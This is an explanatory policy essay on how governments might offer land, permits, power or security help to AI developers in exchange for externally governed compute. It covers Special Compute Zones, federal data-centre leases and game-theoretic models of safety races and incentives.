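# Incentives for AI developers to rely on externally governed compute and services

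## What it means to rely on compute that someone else governs

Compute means the specialised chips on which AI developers build and run their models, and time on those chips. A leading developer needs tens of thousands of these chips, in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city. Compute is *externally governed* when a party other than the developer sets and enforces binding rules on access, security or use, whoever owns the machines. Most developers own their compute or rent it from another company, and within the law they decide for themselves what to run on it. A government that wants to influence those decisions can legislate, and it can also offer developers something useful, such as land, a faster power connection or computing time, on condition that they work in an externally governed facility.

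In 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposed one such bargain in *Special Compute Zones*. It is meant for developers that want a cluster (a group of chips that work together on one job) drawing 5 gigawatts, the output of several nuclear power plants. A new transmission line in the United States takes ten years on average, and permits for a power plant can also take years. In the zones, which remain a proposal, the federal government would help finance the power plant and speed up permitting, so the developer could switch on its chips years earlier. In return, the firms that build, run and use the data centre would have to meet security standards strict enough to keep out the best state-backed hackers. Federal agencies would help screen staff with access to sensitive hardware, and government teams would attack the facility's defences to find gaps. IFP presents those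 tests as help for firms that lack the expertise, though the teams would also learn a good deal about what goes on inside the data centre.

### Training, serving and weights

Developers use compute to train models and to serve them. Training means running vast amounts of data through a model and adjusting its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model to answer users' requests. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable hardware.

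One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but a widely used model produces so many answers that their total compute is also large. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites company estimates of the share that goes to inference, the work of running a trained model. Google put it at 60% of the energy it spent on machine learning from 2019 to 2021, and Amazon's cloud business put it at 90% of its workload. The figures are old, but the difference between training and serving a model matters for any agreement about where the work happens. Training is a single large job that occupies one facility, or a few, for a limited time, while serving continues for as long as the model has customers. A developer could accept outside rules for the training run and then take the weights elsewhere to serve them, unless the terms forbid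 it.

### Owning, operating and governing a facility

Different parties can own a data centre, run it and govern what happens in it. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy announced a $100 billion campus on a former government uranium enrichment site at Paducah, Kentucky. According to POWER's *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site*, the investment firm Brookfield will lease the land and will develop and operate the campus, while the energy company NextEra will own and run the gas plant and the batteries. Neither company is an AI developer. According to WTOP News's *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data center and gas power complex* (2026), a Brookfield spokesman said the firm was still talking to companies that might use the space, and the partners had yet to sign final documents. An AI developer that runs a model at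 Paducah may therefore rely on Brookfield for the data centre, NextEra for power and the federal government for the land.

Who governs a computing facility depends on who can see a workload (a computing job, such as a training run), who can refuse it before it starts, and who can stop it once it is running.

A developer with its own cluster on its own land can do all three. Outsiders can find the building on satellite images and estimate how much power it draws, but they can't tell from this what the chips are computing. A reporting law narrows that gap. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to report the location and size of large clusters. Officials could then learn about a run, but the order gave them no power to refuse it.

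A developer that rents from a commercial cloud company gives up more control. Sastry and colleagues point out that whoever holds a chip controls the network connection through which users reach it, and can shut a user out by disconnecting it. The cloud company can therefore refuse a customer or cut one off in the middle of a run. It knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but to learn what the customer is training it would have to monitor the work itself, which customers have good reason to resist. A government can govern developers through cloud companies by requiring the companies to verify who their customers are, report very large jobs and suspend a customer on request, though the companies depend on those same customers for revenue.

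A government that leases public land to companies has a landlord's powers over them. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) invited companies to build AI data centres on about 245 acres at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Officials may enter the site at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency. The tenant may not sublet or pledge its interest in the lease without written approval. The tenant must be majority American-owned, and the department reviews it for foreign influence throughout the lease and may end the lease if it finds a significant risk that cannot be mitigated. When the lease ends, the tenant must clear the site unless the government chooses to keep the buildings, which it can do without paying for them.

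These terms strictly regulate land and ownership but barely regulate the computing. The general lease requirements include no rule on which models a tenant may train, and an official cannot tell one training run from another by looking at the servers. The department could add such a rule to an individual lease, because a tenant may use the property only for purposes that the lease permits. Without one, its surest way to stop a run is to end the tenancy, which is slow and costly for both sides. A government can therefore know less about the training runs in a data centre on its own land than it would have learned about a private cluster under the 2023 order.

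The rules of a public supercomputer restrict a developer more than a lease does, but only for work that fits on the machine. Staff who answer to the state decide which projects get time, schedule each job and can cancel it. Frontier, at the national laboratory next to the land on offer at Oak Ridge, is one such machine. The United States, Britain and the European Union have all funded public computing for AI on this model.

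Several governments could also own a facility jointly and share the power to approve or stop a training run. Sastry and colleagues discuss both a joint "megaproject" and multiparty control, under which no single party could decide alone to go ahead with a risky run. Who could observe a run and who could stop it would then depend on the voting rules and on which country the machines are in.

### What a government wants from the arrangement

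Visibility is the most modest aim. A law or an agreement between states on the safety of large training runs is of little use if nobody in government knows that a run is taking place.

A second aim is to prevent theft. Training a leading model costs far more than running a stolen copy. IFP argues that developers spend too little on security because they are racing one another, and a firm that paid for defences against Chinese state hackers would fall behind rivals that did not. The firm bears the whole cost of preventing a theft, though much of the harm would fall on the public. The argument for tying help to security is that the help pays the firm for a precaution that mostly benefits others.

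Some people want governments to be able to stop a training run. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on this question, and they think the present course will probably end in catastrophe. They argue that an off switch would also help against terrorism and instability between states, so one could want it without sharing their forecast. But the same powers could be used to stop a lawful run, and a register of who is training what would be a target for spies. Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing compute in some form, warn of threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and too much power in too few hands.

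Sastry and colleagues give two reasons why it would not be enough for governments to police only the use of finished models, as they do with most products. A single copy of a model runs on relatively few chips, so nobody can reliably find every copy. Some dangers also arise before any customer uses the model, for instance when a developer uses it internally with weak precautions. They find compute the easiest training input to govern because of four properties.

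Large computing clusters are detectable. One Amazon cluster of 20,000 chips, for example, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Paducah's planned computing load is over 1.2 gigawatts, nearly fifty times as much. Such facilities need permits, substations and cooling plant, and they are visible from the air. A determined state could hide one underground or inside another industrial site, at extra expense, and developers might learn to spread training over many smaller sites.

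It is *excludable*: the holder of a chip can keep others from using it.

Compute is *quantifiable*. A cluster of N chips, each capable of r operations a second, performs N × r × u × t operations in t seconds if a fraction u of its capacity does useful work. For example, 20,000 chips at 10¹⁵ operations a second, with 40% of capacity in useful work, would need about 145 days to reach the 10²⁶ operations at which the 2023 order required a report. An official who knows what is in a building can therefore work out which training runs are possible there. Nobody can do a similar calculation for a research team's talent. The calculation measures only the size of a run, though, and as algorithms improve, developers get more capable models from the same number of operations.

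Finally, compute comes from a *concentrated supply chain*. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues reported that the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML could build, and that Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. Those shares can shift, but for now the few governments with these companies on their territory have far more to offer or withhold than the rest.

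Governing the place where a model is trained does not guarantee control of the model afterwards, because its weights can be copied. A chip has finite capacity, so one user's work takes up room that another could use, and the chip's holder can disconnect a user and know that the use has ended. A copy of the weights costs almost nothing to make, works as well as the original, and remains usable if the original is deleted. Uranium, the usual comparison, does not present this problem in the same form. Law and secrecy help to contain information like this, but imperfectly. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Hardware still limits what someone can do with stolen weights, since serving a popular model to its users takes thousands of chips, but a thief with a narrower purpose needs far fewer.

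### Firms and states, offers and orders

If a developer on American soil turns down a lease with security terms, Congress can still impose those terms on everyone. If a country turns down another state's offer, that state can only resort to pressure or denial, such as the limits that the United States placed on chip sales to China in October 2022. A country that relies on data centres abroad, or on foreign-owned ones at home, exposes itself to espionage, sabotage, price rises and political interference, so it may prefer worse hardware that it controls. States sometimes make rival offers to developers too. IFP describes Gulf governments that court American developers with cheap energy and large sums of money.

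Incentives also differ from mandates. A developer can decline an incentive, such as IFP's zones, and lose only the benefit, but it faces a penalty if it ignores a mandate, such as the 2023 reporting duty. In practice the two overlap. Conditions that a firm was free to refuse become binding once it signs, and when the benefit is a faster permit, the state is offering relief from a delay that its own rules help to cause.

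### How much private money is already there

How much a state can add depends on what developers can already get without it. By June 2026, more than $500 billion had gone into new AI data centres in the United States, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026). Private investment planned for Paducah alone totals $100 billion, and Brookfield expects about 70% of that to go on servers, chips and other equipment. By comparison, Japan's publicly funded scientific supercomputer, Fugaku, cost nearly $1 billion.

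The federal government mostly contributes the site and is not trying to match these sums. The Energy Department's Oak Ridge notice, *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*, describes leases that applicants alone would fund. The detailed terms require a project to be viable without any government contribution, apart from loans for which a developer may apply. A good site does save time. Paducah already has transmission capacity, water, fibre and roads, and the partners say these allowed work to start earlier, according to a joint statement quoted in Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky*. They still do not expect to finish before 2032.

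Bazilian and Owens judge from the early record that a federal site can remove one bottleneck but leaves the harder ones: the lease, environmental review, power supply, grid connection, financing and construction (*The Federal AI Land Rush Is an Execution Test*, 2026). The National Nuclear Security Administration asked for proposals for the Savannah River Site in South Carolina in September 2025. By July 2026, it had chosen Amentum to begin negotiating a lease (MeriTalk, *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*).

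## When a developer gains by accepting the offer

A developer that can already raise billions of dollars for its own data centre will accept outside rules only if it gets enough in return. Under what economists call the *participation condition*, a firm joins a scheme if its net gain from joining exceeds its *outside option*, the best result it could get by refusing. An AI developer's outside option might be its own cluster, a contract with a cloud company or a site in another country.

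Suppose a government arranges its offer in tiers, with stricter rules and more help at each step. In any given tier, the developer receives a benefit worth B, spends C on compliance and bears an expected loss L from giving an outsider a say over its work. It chooses the tier with the highest B − C − L, provided that this exceeds the value of its best alternative to accepting the offer. It moves up a tier only if B rises by more than C and L combined.

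Guards, staff screening and slower working methods count towards C, and a firm can price them fairly well. L is harder to estimate because it depends on what the firm expects officials to do. If the firm sees a 5% chance each year that officials will halt a training run, and a halt would cost it $2 billion, this risk alone adds $100 million a year to L. A firm that doubts the government's promises will estimate a higher L for the same contract.

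### Why the largest firm may choose the weakest rules

The table below gives invented figures, in millions of dollars a year, for a start-up and a frontier firm (one that trains the most capable models). The costs include L, and both firms have an outside option of zero.

| Developer and tier | Benefit | Costs | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up, tier 1 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Start-up, tier 2 | 60 | 25 | 35 |
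| Start-up, tier 3 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Frontier firm, tier 1 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Frontier firm, tier 2 | 200 | 250 | −50 |
| Frontier firm, tier 3 | 900 | 1,200 | −300 |

The start-up picks tier 2. Moving there from tier 1 adds 40 in benefit and 20 in costs, while going on to tier 3 would add another 40 in benefit but 55 in costs. The frontier firm picks tier 1, because tier 2 would add 150 in benefit and 230 in costs. The developer whose models worry governments most therefore ends up under the weakest rules. To move it to the top tier, the government would have to raise the benefit there from 900 to more than 1,230, because the firm would face 1,200 in costs there and already nets 30 in tier 1.

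The more generous the entry tier is, the more the government must offer to attract a firm to the strict tier. If tier 1 gave the frontier firm 150 instead of 50, the top benefit would have to exceed 1,330. If the government abolished tier 1, a top benefit above 1,200 would be enough, but a firm that still refused would face no conditions at all. A good offer from elsewhere has the same effect as a generous tier 1. If a foreign site were worth a net 100 to the frontier firm, the firm would prefer it to tier 1, and the top benefit would have to exceed 1,300.

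Officials do not know these figures, and a firm has good reason to overstate its costs when it negotiates. They also cannot sensibly pay every firm in the top tier the same sum. The start-up would move up for anything over 115, so a payment of 1,240 would give it more than ten times what it needed. Benefits in kind partly avoid this overpayment, because an early power connection is worth far more to a firm that plans to use gigawatts than to a start-up.

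### Security in a race

As IFP warns, a firm falls behind its rivals if it is the only one to pay for security. But two rivals may both be better off if both buy it, because a thief who sells copies of either model takes business from both. This table shows invented yearly profits, again in millions of dollars, with firm A's profit first in each pair.

| | B buys security | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
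| **A buys security** | 60, 60 | 20, 80 |
| **A skips it** | 80, 20 | 40, 40 |

A earns 20 more by skipping security whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore skip it and earn 40 each, though they would earn 60 each if both bought it. Now suppose a government pays 25 to any firm that buys security. A then earns 5 more by buying, whether B buys (85 rather than 80) or skips (45 rather than 40). The same is true for B, so both buy and end up with 85 each, including the 25 from the government.

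The offer has to be open to both developers. If only A could claim the 25, A would buy security and earn 45, while B would skip security and earn 80, twice what B had before.

Sometimes firms need assurance about what their rivals will do more than they need money. If a firm that skipped security while its rival had it earned 55 rather than 80, neither firm would want to be the first to drop security when both had it, or the first to buy it when neither did.

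*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when profit-seeking firms would slow development without government involvement. It was written after Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower frontier development in September 2026 and several rival executives backed him. In the model, two firms each choose a development speed between zero and one, while safety research advances at a fixed speed within that range. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

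Suppose two firms are level with each other and with safety research. Their profits would grow by 4% a year if both raced, and by 2% a year, without risk, if both slowed to the pace of safety research. Racing together then pays only if the risk of disaster is below about 2% a year. In general, the threshold is (1 − g)(α − β), where g is the speed of safety research, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it.

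Each firm must also consider what it could gain by pulling ahead alone, so the full solution has three ranges of risk. At low risk, both firms race. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A reliable way for the firms to check on each other might then achieve as much as government payments for restraint. At high risk, racing is no longer stable, and a government that paid for restraint would be paying for something the firms would do anyway. But the firms in this model count only their own lost profits, so they may keep racing at a risk the public would reject.

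Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide new capabilities for a time, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Externally governed compute could remove the fear of a secret lead if officials could see every competitor's training runs and vouch for what they saw. A firm that joined alone would open its own work to inspection without learning anything about its rivals' work, so part of B depends on how many rivals also accept the offer.

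*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. In each round, paired players chose a safe move, worth one step of progress, or an unsafe one, worth one and a half. Unsafe moves also raised a player's private risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game, each player earns 1.0 a round if both play safe and 2.0 if neither does. If they differ, the safe player earns 0.6 and the unsafe one 2.4. An unsafe move therefore earns 1.4 more whatever the rival does, so a reward for safety would have to exceed 1.4 a round to reverse the immediate incentive.

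The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at higher risk, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% risk groups. A player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe moves either. In later exploratory analyses of 338 players, people were more likely to play unsafe after their rival had done so, at roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds in the most detailed analyses. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was weaker. These patterns need a new experiment to confirm them, and the players were not running companies. If the patterns do hold for developers, a benefit that stops a careful firm from falling behind should encourage caution more than a warning about the danger would.

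### Rewards and penalties in models of an AI race

Little data exists on how AI companies trade safety for speed, so researchers have simulated it. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced the model on which much of this work is based. Two developers race through W rounds of work towards a large prize B, and share a smaller income b in each round. A safe developer bears a cost c per round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids this cost and moves at a faster speed s > 1, but with probability p it loses everything to a setback. A population of simulated developers plays this game repeatedly, and developers tend to copy whoever is earning more. Biologists and economists use this method, called evolutionary game theory, to see which behaviour spreads.

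In a typical short race, W is 100, B is 10,000, b is 4, c is 1 and s is 1.5. If the risk of a setback is 60%, two safe developers earn an average of about 51 each per round, and two unsafe ones about 31. When an unsafe developer meets a safe one, the unsafe developer earns about 61 and the safe one 0.6. As in the two-firm table above, each developer earns more by cutting corners, but both earn less when both cut corners than when both are safe.

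When the prize is large, it dominates these sums. A pair of safe developers splits the prize at speed 1, while a pair of unsafe ones splits it at speed s but keeps it only with probability 1 − p. The safe pair therefore earns more if 1 > (1 − p)s, which means p > 1 − 1/s. For safety to spread by imitation, a developer that meets safe and unsafe rivals equally often must earn more by playing safe. This requires a higher risk, p > 1 − 1/(3s), because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from every safe one it meets. With s at 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers play safe without regulation. Between 33% and 78%, they would earn more if they all played safe, but imitation leads them to cut corners. Han and colleagues call for regulation only in this *dilemma zone*.

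They conclude that when the risk is below 33%, risk-taking is best for everyone and rules would do harm. But they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to the public, such as damage from the use of stolen AI model weights. A government that counted such harm would want safety at some risk levels below 33%, and would have to pay for it at those levels too.

The length of the race also matters. When the prize is many thousands of rounds away, the steady income from each round outweighs it, and safe developers do well even at a risk of 60%. A firm that believes a decisive breakthrough is close will therefore want more in return for slowing down than one that expects decades of ordinary competition.

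*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds rewards and penalties that developers give one another. A safe developer can speed up another safe developer by x, for instance by lending staff or sharing knowledge, but loses y of its own speed. It can also slow an unsafe rival, at some disadvantage to itself, for instance by reporting the rival to the authorities.

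Rewards help only if they speed up the recipient more than they slow the giver. A developer that rewards others can compete with unsafe ones when p > 1 − (1 + x − y)/(3s). If a reward adds 3 to the recipient's speed (x) and takes 1.5 from the giver's (y), the threshold falls from 78% to 44%. Even so, developers that give rewards stay rare, because a developer that accepts rewards and gives none always does better. Reward-givers displace some unsafe developers, then lose out to safe free-riders, which are in turn vulnerable to unsafe developers. Across most of the dilemma zone, penalties reduced unsafe behaviour at least as well as rewards, and they could work even when they slowed the punisher as much as the offender. Rewards did better only where they slowed the giver a lot and sped up the recipient far more.

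A government that paid for the reward would remove the free-riding. Han and colleagues did not simulate this case, but their payoffs can be stretched to cover it. The subsidy helps only a little while the safe firm remains slower than its unsafe rival, with 0.4 of extra speed lowering the threshold from 78% to 69%. Once the extra speed exceeds 0.5, the safe firm becomes the faster of the two and takes the whole prize, so safety is the better choice at any level of risk. A benefit that comes as speed must therefore more than make up for the delay that security causes. IFP's special compute zones would do this if the years saved on power exceeded the time lost to screening, inspections and isolated networks.

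These results come from a population in which any developer may compete with any other. In the real industry, a few firms compete in many markets and many firms compete in only one. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) reports that the conflict between speed and safety is much milder in uneven networks like this, which would make large rewards less necessary.

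### How help can make a race more dangerous

In the models of Han et al., a safe developer runs no risk however fast it goes, so a reward that speeds it up does no harm. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, risk depends on how far the most capable system is ahead of safety research, regardless of its developer's precautions. Their model doesn't include subsidies, but under that assumption a faster power connection would let the leader get further ahead of safety research sooner, raising the risk for both firms.

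The appropriate assumption depends on the danger. A well-guarded data centre protects against theft at any speed of development, but it does little about a model that is dangerous even if it is never stolen. A government that offers firms faster development in return for better security may therefore prevent thefts while bringing forward every other risk from the same models. To avoid this, it would have to set conditions on what the firm trains and when, which would raise L for the firms it most wants to attract.

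A reward also backfires if a firm can collect it without complying, because a subsidised power supply, for example, would help an unsafe developer move faster. Someone therefore has to check that firms comply, and needs a reason to check well. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, model a market in which governments license private regulators to inspect AI companies. A regulator can give up 1 unit of profit to invest in good tools and catch 60% of unsafe companies, or do without the tools and catch none.

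Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails in the model. Companies behave well when they see that a regulator has good tools, so the regulator has nobody to catch and earns nothing from its investment. It then stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again. Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator by default and taking the money back from any that missed an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2, slightly more than the cost of good tools, many regulators invest and companies in the dilemma zone become safer. The scheme's weakness is that somebody else must discover the companies a regulator missed. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), which adds the people who use AI systems to the model, also finds that regulators' incentives matter and that good regulation emerges only if it is not too expensive to carry out.

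Inspectors at a governed data centre should therefore not depend on finding violations for their income. They should also stand to lose something if someone later steals the weights of a model they certified as secure.

### Who joins, and what changes because of it

Firms that already have good security will be the first to join a voluntary scheme, because compliance costs them almost nothing. This *self-selection* makes the scheme look successful and may leave the worst risks outside it. A government should care about *additionality*, the change in behaviour that the offer caused.

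Suppose ten developers each accept a benefit worth $60 million a year in return for security that costs $25 million, and six of them already had this security. The government spends $600 million and changes the behaviour of only four firms, at $150 million each. If it measures success by the number of members, it will report ten successes. This problem is most likely in cheap entry tiers, whose conditions are often cheap to meet because firms nearly meet them already. The frontier firm in the earlier example, which spends 20 to receive 50 in tier 1, may be changing very little.

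To measure additionality, an evaluator would compare firms that received the offer with similar firms that did not. Han (2021), in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, mentions schemes that reward people for taking part in something worthwhile, such as programmes to reduce smoking in pregnancy and lotteries for people vaccinated against Covid-19. These schemes involve enough people to compare groups. Comparing frontier AI developers would be harder because there are only a handful, each is different, and they would know they were being observed. Barnett and Scher list how a government could promote strong security for model weights among about 400 open research questions.

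A government could instead demand something that a firm plainly does not do already, such as moving its next training run into a governed facility. Officials could then see the change without a control group, though they still could not be sure whether the firm had planned to make it anyway. The government would also have to offer more to persuade the firm.

Self-selection is less of a problem in the model from *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021). Developers can promise each other to act safely, and only those who have promised can be penalised for cutting corners. When the risk is low, most developers make no promise and take the risk, which the researchers consider a good result. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most common type of developer makes the promise, keeps it and punishes those who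 break theirs.

Staying out brings no advantage in that zone because committed developers are assumed to play safe only with rivals that have also committed, and to cut corners otherwise. A developer that refuses therefore never races against a careful opponent. No government would want to copy this rule, which in a governed facility would let members drop their security whenever a competitor stayed outside. Without that clause or some other way to make refusal unattractive, the firm outside keeps its speed advantage over everyone inside.

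Han studies how to divide a fixed budget between getting players to join an agreement and getting them to keep it. His model is about cooperation in general and does not include AI. Players decide whether to join at a cost, then whether to cooperate as promised. He finds that the more it costs to join, the larger the share of the budget that should reward joining. Past a certain share, though, too little money is left to make compliance worthwhile, and the population fills with players who join, collect the reward and break the agreement. A developer that receives land or a power line on signing, years before anyone can test its security, could do the same.

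### The cost of rewards against penalties

A penalty that works costs a government less than a subsidy. In the two-firm table, a fine of 25 on any firm that skips security has the same effect as a payment of 25 to any firm that buys it. The payments cost the government 50 a year while both firms comply. If both comply under the threat of a fine, neither is fined, and the government pays only for enforcement.

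When firms can refuse to take part, penalties lose much of this advantage because they don't apply to firms that never join. Rewards both encourage compliance and make joining more attractive. By Han's formulas, with a budget of 2 units per player, rewards can sustain honest participation until an agreement costs 6 units to maintain, while penalties can do so only until it costs 2. Penalties outperformed rewards only when both the budget and the cost of joining were small. Han assumes a unit of budget buys as much reward as punishment, but notes that rewards may cost an institution more once most players comply and can claim them.

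In their 2020 study of AI races, Han and colleagues advise governments to choose between penalties and rewards according to what they know about the risk. If officials know early that a technology is very dangerous, as with new aircraft or medicines, strong penalties are more powerful. If they are unsure, rewards are safer, because heavy penalties can suppress development that would have turned out well. This advice relies on the same narrow measure of welfare as before, and a government that worries about stolen weights has more reason to risk being too strict than the model reflects.

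Rewards and penalties can also work together. Suppose a new law obliges the frontier firm that would not leave tier 1 for less than 1,230 to spend $600 million a year on security, whether or not it accepts any offer. For simplicity, assume that this covers everything tiers 1 and 2 require, and half of what the firm would bear in tier 3. The firm now loses 600 if it refuses the offer, 550 in tier 1, 400 in tier 2 and 300 in tier 3. It therefore chooses tier 3, even though the government has not raised the benefit above 900. Any legal requirement above 500 would have led to the same choice. However, the firm is $330 million a year worse off than before the law, so it has good reason to lobby against the law or move its training runs to a country without such a law.

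## Land, permits and power in exchange for security

IFP's Special Compute Zones would benefit developers mainly by saving them time. This would cost the government less than a cash subsidy of the same value, because much of the delay comes from federal reviews that officials can shorten and waiting lists that they can move a buyer up.

### How the zones would save time

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action before they approve it. The law covers a data centre or power plant that uses federal land or money. If the government offers federal land as a benefit, the project therefore needs a review, and opponents can sue if they think the review was inadequate.

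IFP wants agencies to use *categorical exclusions* more often. These cover work that normally has little effect on the environment, and with one an agency can finish in weeks a review that might otherwise last years. Almost all federal highway projects (more than 99.5% in the 2022 fiscal year) qualified for one. Developers must still obey laws that directly limit environmental harm, such as the Clean Water Act.

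The second tool is the Defense Production Act, which gives the president wide powers over industry for national defence. Under Title I, he can make suppliers fill certain orders first. IFP proposes using this power for gas turbines, transformers and switchgear. It reports that GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had sold out beyond 2030. But a priority order doesn't produce an extra turbine, so the next buyer in the queue, which might be a utility that supplies homes, waits longer.

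Title III lets the president lend money or promise to buy a product "without regard to the limitations of existing law". IFP thinks this clause might let agencies skip some environmental reviews and override local zoning rules, but concedes that projects under the Act have so far gone through NEPA reviews, which federal regulations require. IFP expects judges to defer to the president on national security. A developer that relied on the clause would be betting billions of dollars on an untested legal argument, and a lost lawsuit could use up all the time it had saved.

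Loans would help with newer sources of power. The developer of a small nuclear reactor may have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on design and licensing before receiving any money from a federal loan. IFP suggests that the Department of Energy release these loans in instalments as a project reaches agreed milestones.

These instalments are the only graduated benefit in the proposal, and they depend on milestones for the power plant, so a developer would get nothing extra for better security. The other benefits go in full to any cluster of at least 5 gigawatts that meets the full security standard, and other clusters get none of them. This avoids one problem with tiers, which is that a frontier firm could settle for an easy lower one. But a firm that would have accepted moderately strict rules gets no help and faces no conditions.

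### How secure is secure enough

A bargain over security requires a way to measure security. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels for AI. Each level describes the attackers that a developer could probably stop from stealing its model weights.

At SL1, the developer can stop amateurs. At SL2, it can also stop professional hackers who work alone or in small groups and look for easy targets. SL3 adds criminal syndicates and the developer's own disloyal staff. SL4 adds routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies, each with a budget of up to about $10 million. SL5 adds those agencies' top-priority operations, which might cost as much as $1 billion.

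IFP wants protection against the most sophisticated attackers, which is SL5 on RAND's scale. It lists existing federal standards rather than RAND's levels. These include the top level of the Pentagon's certificate for contractors and the strictest rules for cloud companies that serve the government. IFP also asks for the highest stage of "zero trust", a design in which each user or program can reach only what its current task requires.

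Several of these standards have lower levels, so a government could offer tiered incentives, such as faster permits for a developer that reached the middle level and a power plant for one that reached the top. IFP asks for the top level from the start.

IFP admits that the standards have another weakness, which is that they were not written for AI data centres. The Pentagon's certificate, for instance, is meant to protect sensitive government documents on a contractor's computers. An inspector can confirm that a developer has met every requirement in such a standard. It is harder to confirm that a developer has reached one of RAND's levels, because they depend on whether a particular attacker would fail, and the most direct way to find out is to try an attack.

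The government would provide security expertise as well as set rules. Besides the staff screening and test attacks described earlier, IFP wants intelligence agencies to warn data-centre operators about planned thefts or sabotage and guard against tampering by tracking chip shipments. National laboratories would research better defences for the hardware.

Faster access to power can offset the cost of security, but developers also lack expertise that only the intelligence agencies can provide. The agencies could help developers anywhere. If the government reserves this help for firms in the zones, developers that build elsewhere will have weaker defences than they could have had, and foreign agencies will presumably try to steal from them first.

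IFP points to earlier programmes that tied money to security. Chipmakers that took grants under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 had to show how they would protect their manufacturing secrets, and the Commerce Department can take the money back if they break the conditions. But if a developer started training two years early and then neglected security, the government could not take back those two years. It would need some other penalty, such as a fine or the right to cut off power.

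### What a faster start is worth

A developer would accept strict rules in exchange for speed only if delay costs it a lot. IFP gives figures for Nvidia's H100 that can be used to estimate that cost, though the H100 was already an older chip when IFP published the proposal in 2025.

Building a data centre around H100s cost about $45,000 per chip. Spread over a working life of four years, this comes to $11,250 a year. The chip draws 700 watts at its peak. IFP assumes that it runs at 80% of the peak and that cooling and other overheads add a quarter, which brings the average back to 700 watts. At 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year's electricity for one chip costs

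0.7 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.09 ≈ $552.

One gigawatt can supply about 1.43 million chips at 700 watts each. If they all sit idle for a year because they have no power connection, the owner loses 1.43 million × $11,250, or about $16 billion. If the government gave the owner free electricity for a year, the owner would save 1.43 million × $552, or about $0.8 billion. A year of free electricity is therefore worth about as much as a connection that arrives 18 days earlier.

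The planned Paducah campus provides a rough check with newer prices. Equipment accounts for about $70 billion of the planned spending there, and WTOP News puts the campus at 1.8 gigawatts. That is about $39 billion per gigawatt, or $9.7 billion a year if the equipment also lasts four years. At the same electricity price, a year of free power would be worth about 30 days of earlier operation. Speed is still worth far more than cheap power, but the gap is narrower than in the H100 estimate because this calculation leaves out the buildings and the power plant, which the H100 figure partly includes.

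Developers seem willing to pay extra for power. Microsoft promised to buy all the output of a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island for 20 years, at a price that the Institute for Progress describes as above the market rate.

The $16 billion is the loss to an owner that has already bought the chips and has nowhere else to put them. A developer that has not yet ordered chips loses only the profit it would have made, though in a race this might be large. A developer with a second site can install the chips there. The participation condition depends on how much sooner the zone would be ready than the next best site.

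Suppose a zone could supply 1 gigawatt 12 months earlier than any other site, but the security work took three months. The developer would gain nine months, worth about $12 billion at the H100 figures. If another site were only four months behind the zone, the developer would gain one month, worth $1.3 billion. That gain would have to cover guards, staff screening and the risk that officials interfere with its work. The same zone with the same rules could therefore be worthwhile for one developer but not for another, depending on how soon each could get power elsewhere.

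### From Order 14141 to Order 14318

President Biden tried a version of this exchange in Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which he signed six days before he left office in January 2025. The order directed the Departments of Defense and Energy to each look for at least three sites on federal land and lease them to companies that wanted to build frontier AI data centres. Agencies would try to issue every construction permit by the end of 2025, and the data centres would run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

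The order offered land and faster permits but no funding. The companies had to pay market rent and cover the cost of environmental reviews, new transmission lines and the eventual removal of the buildings. They also had to buy enough new clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour.

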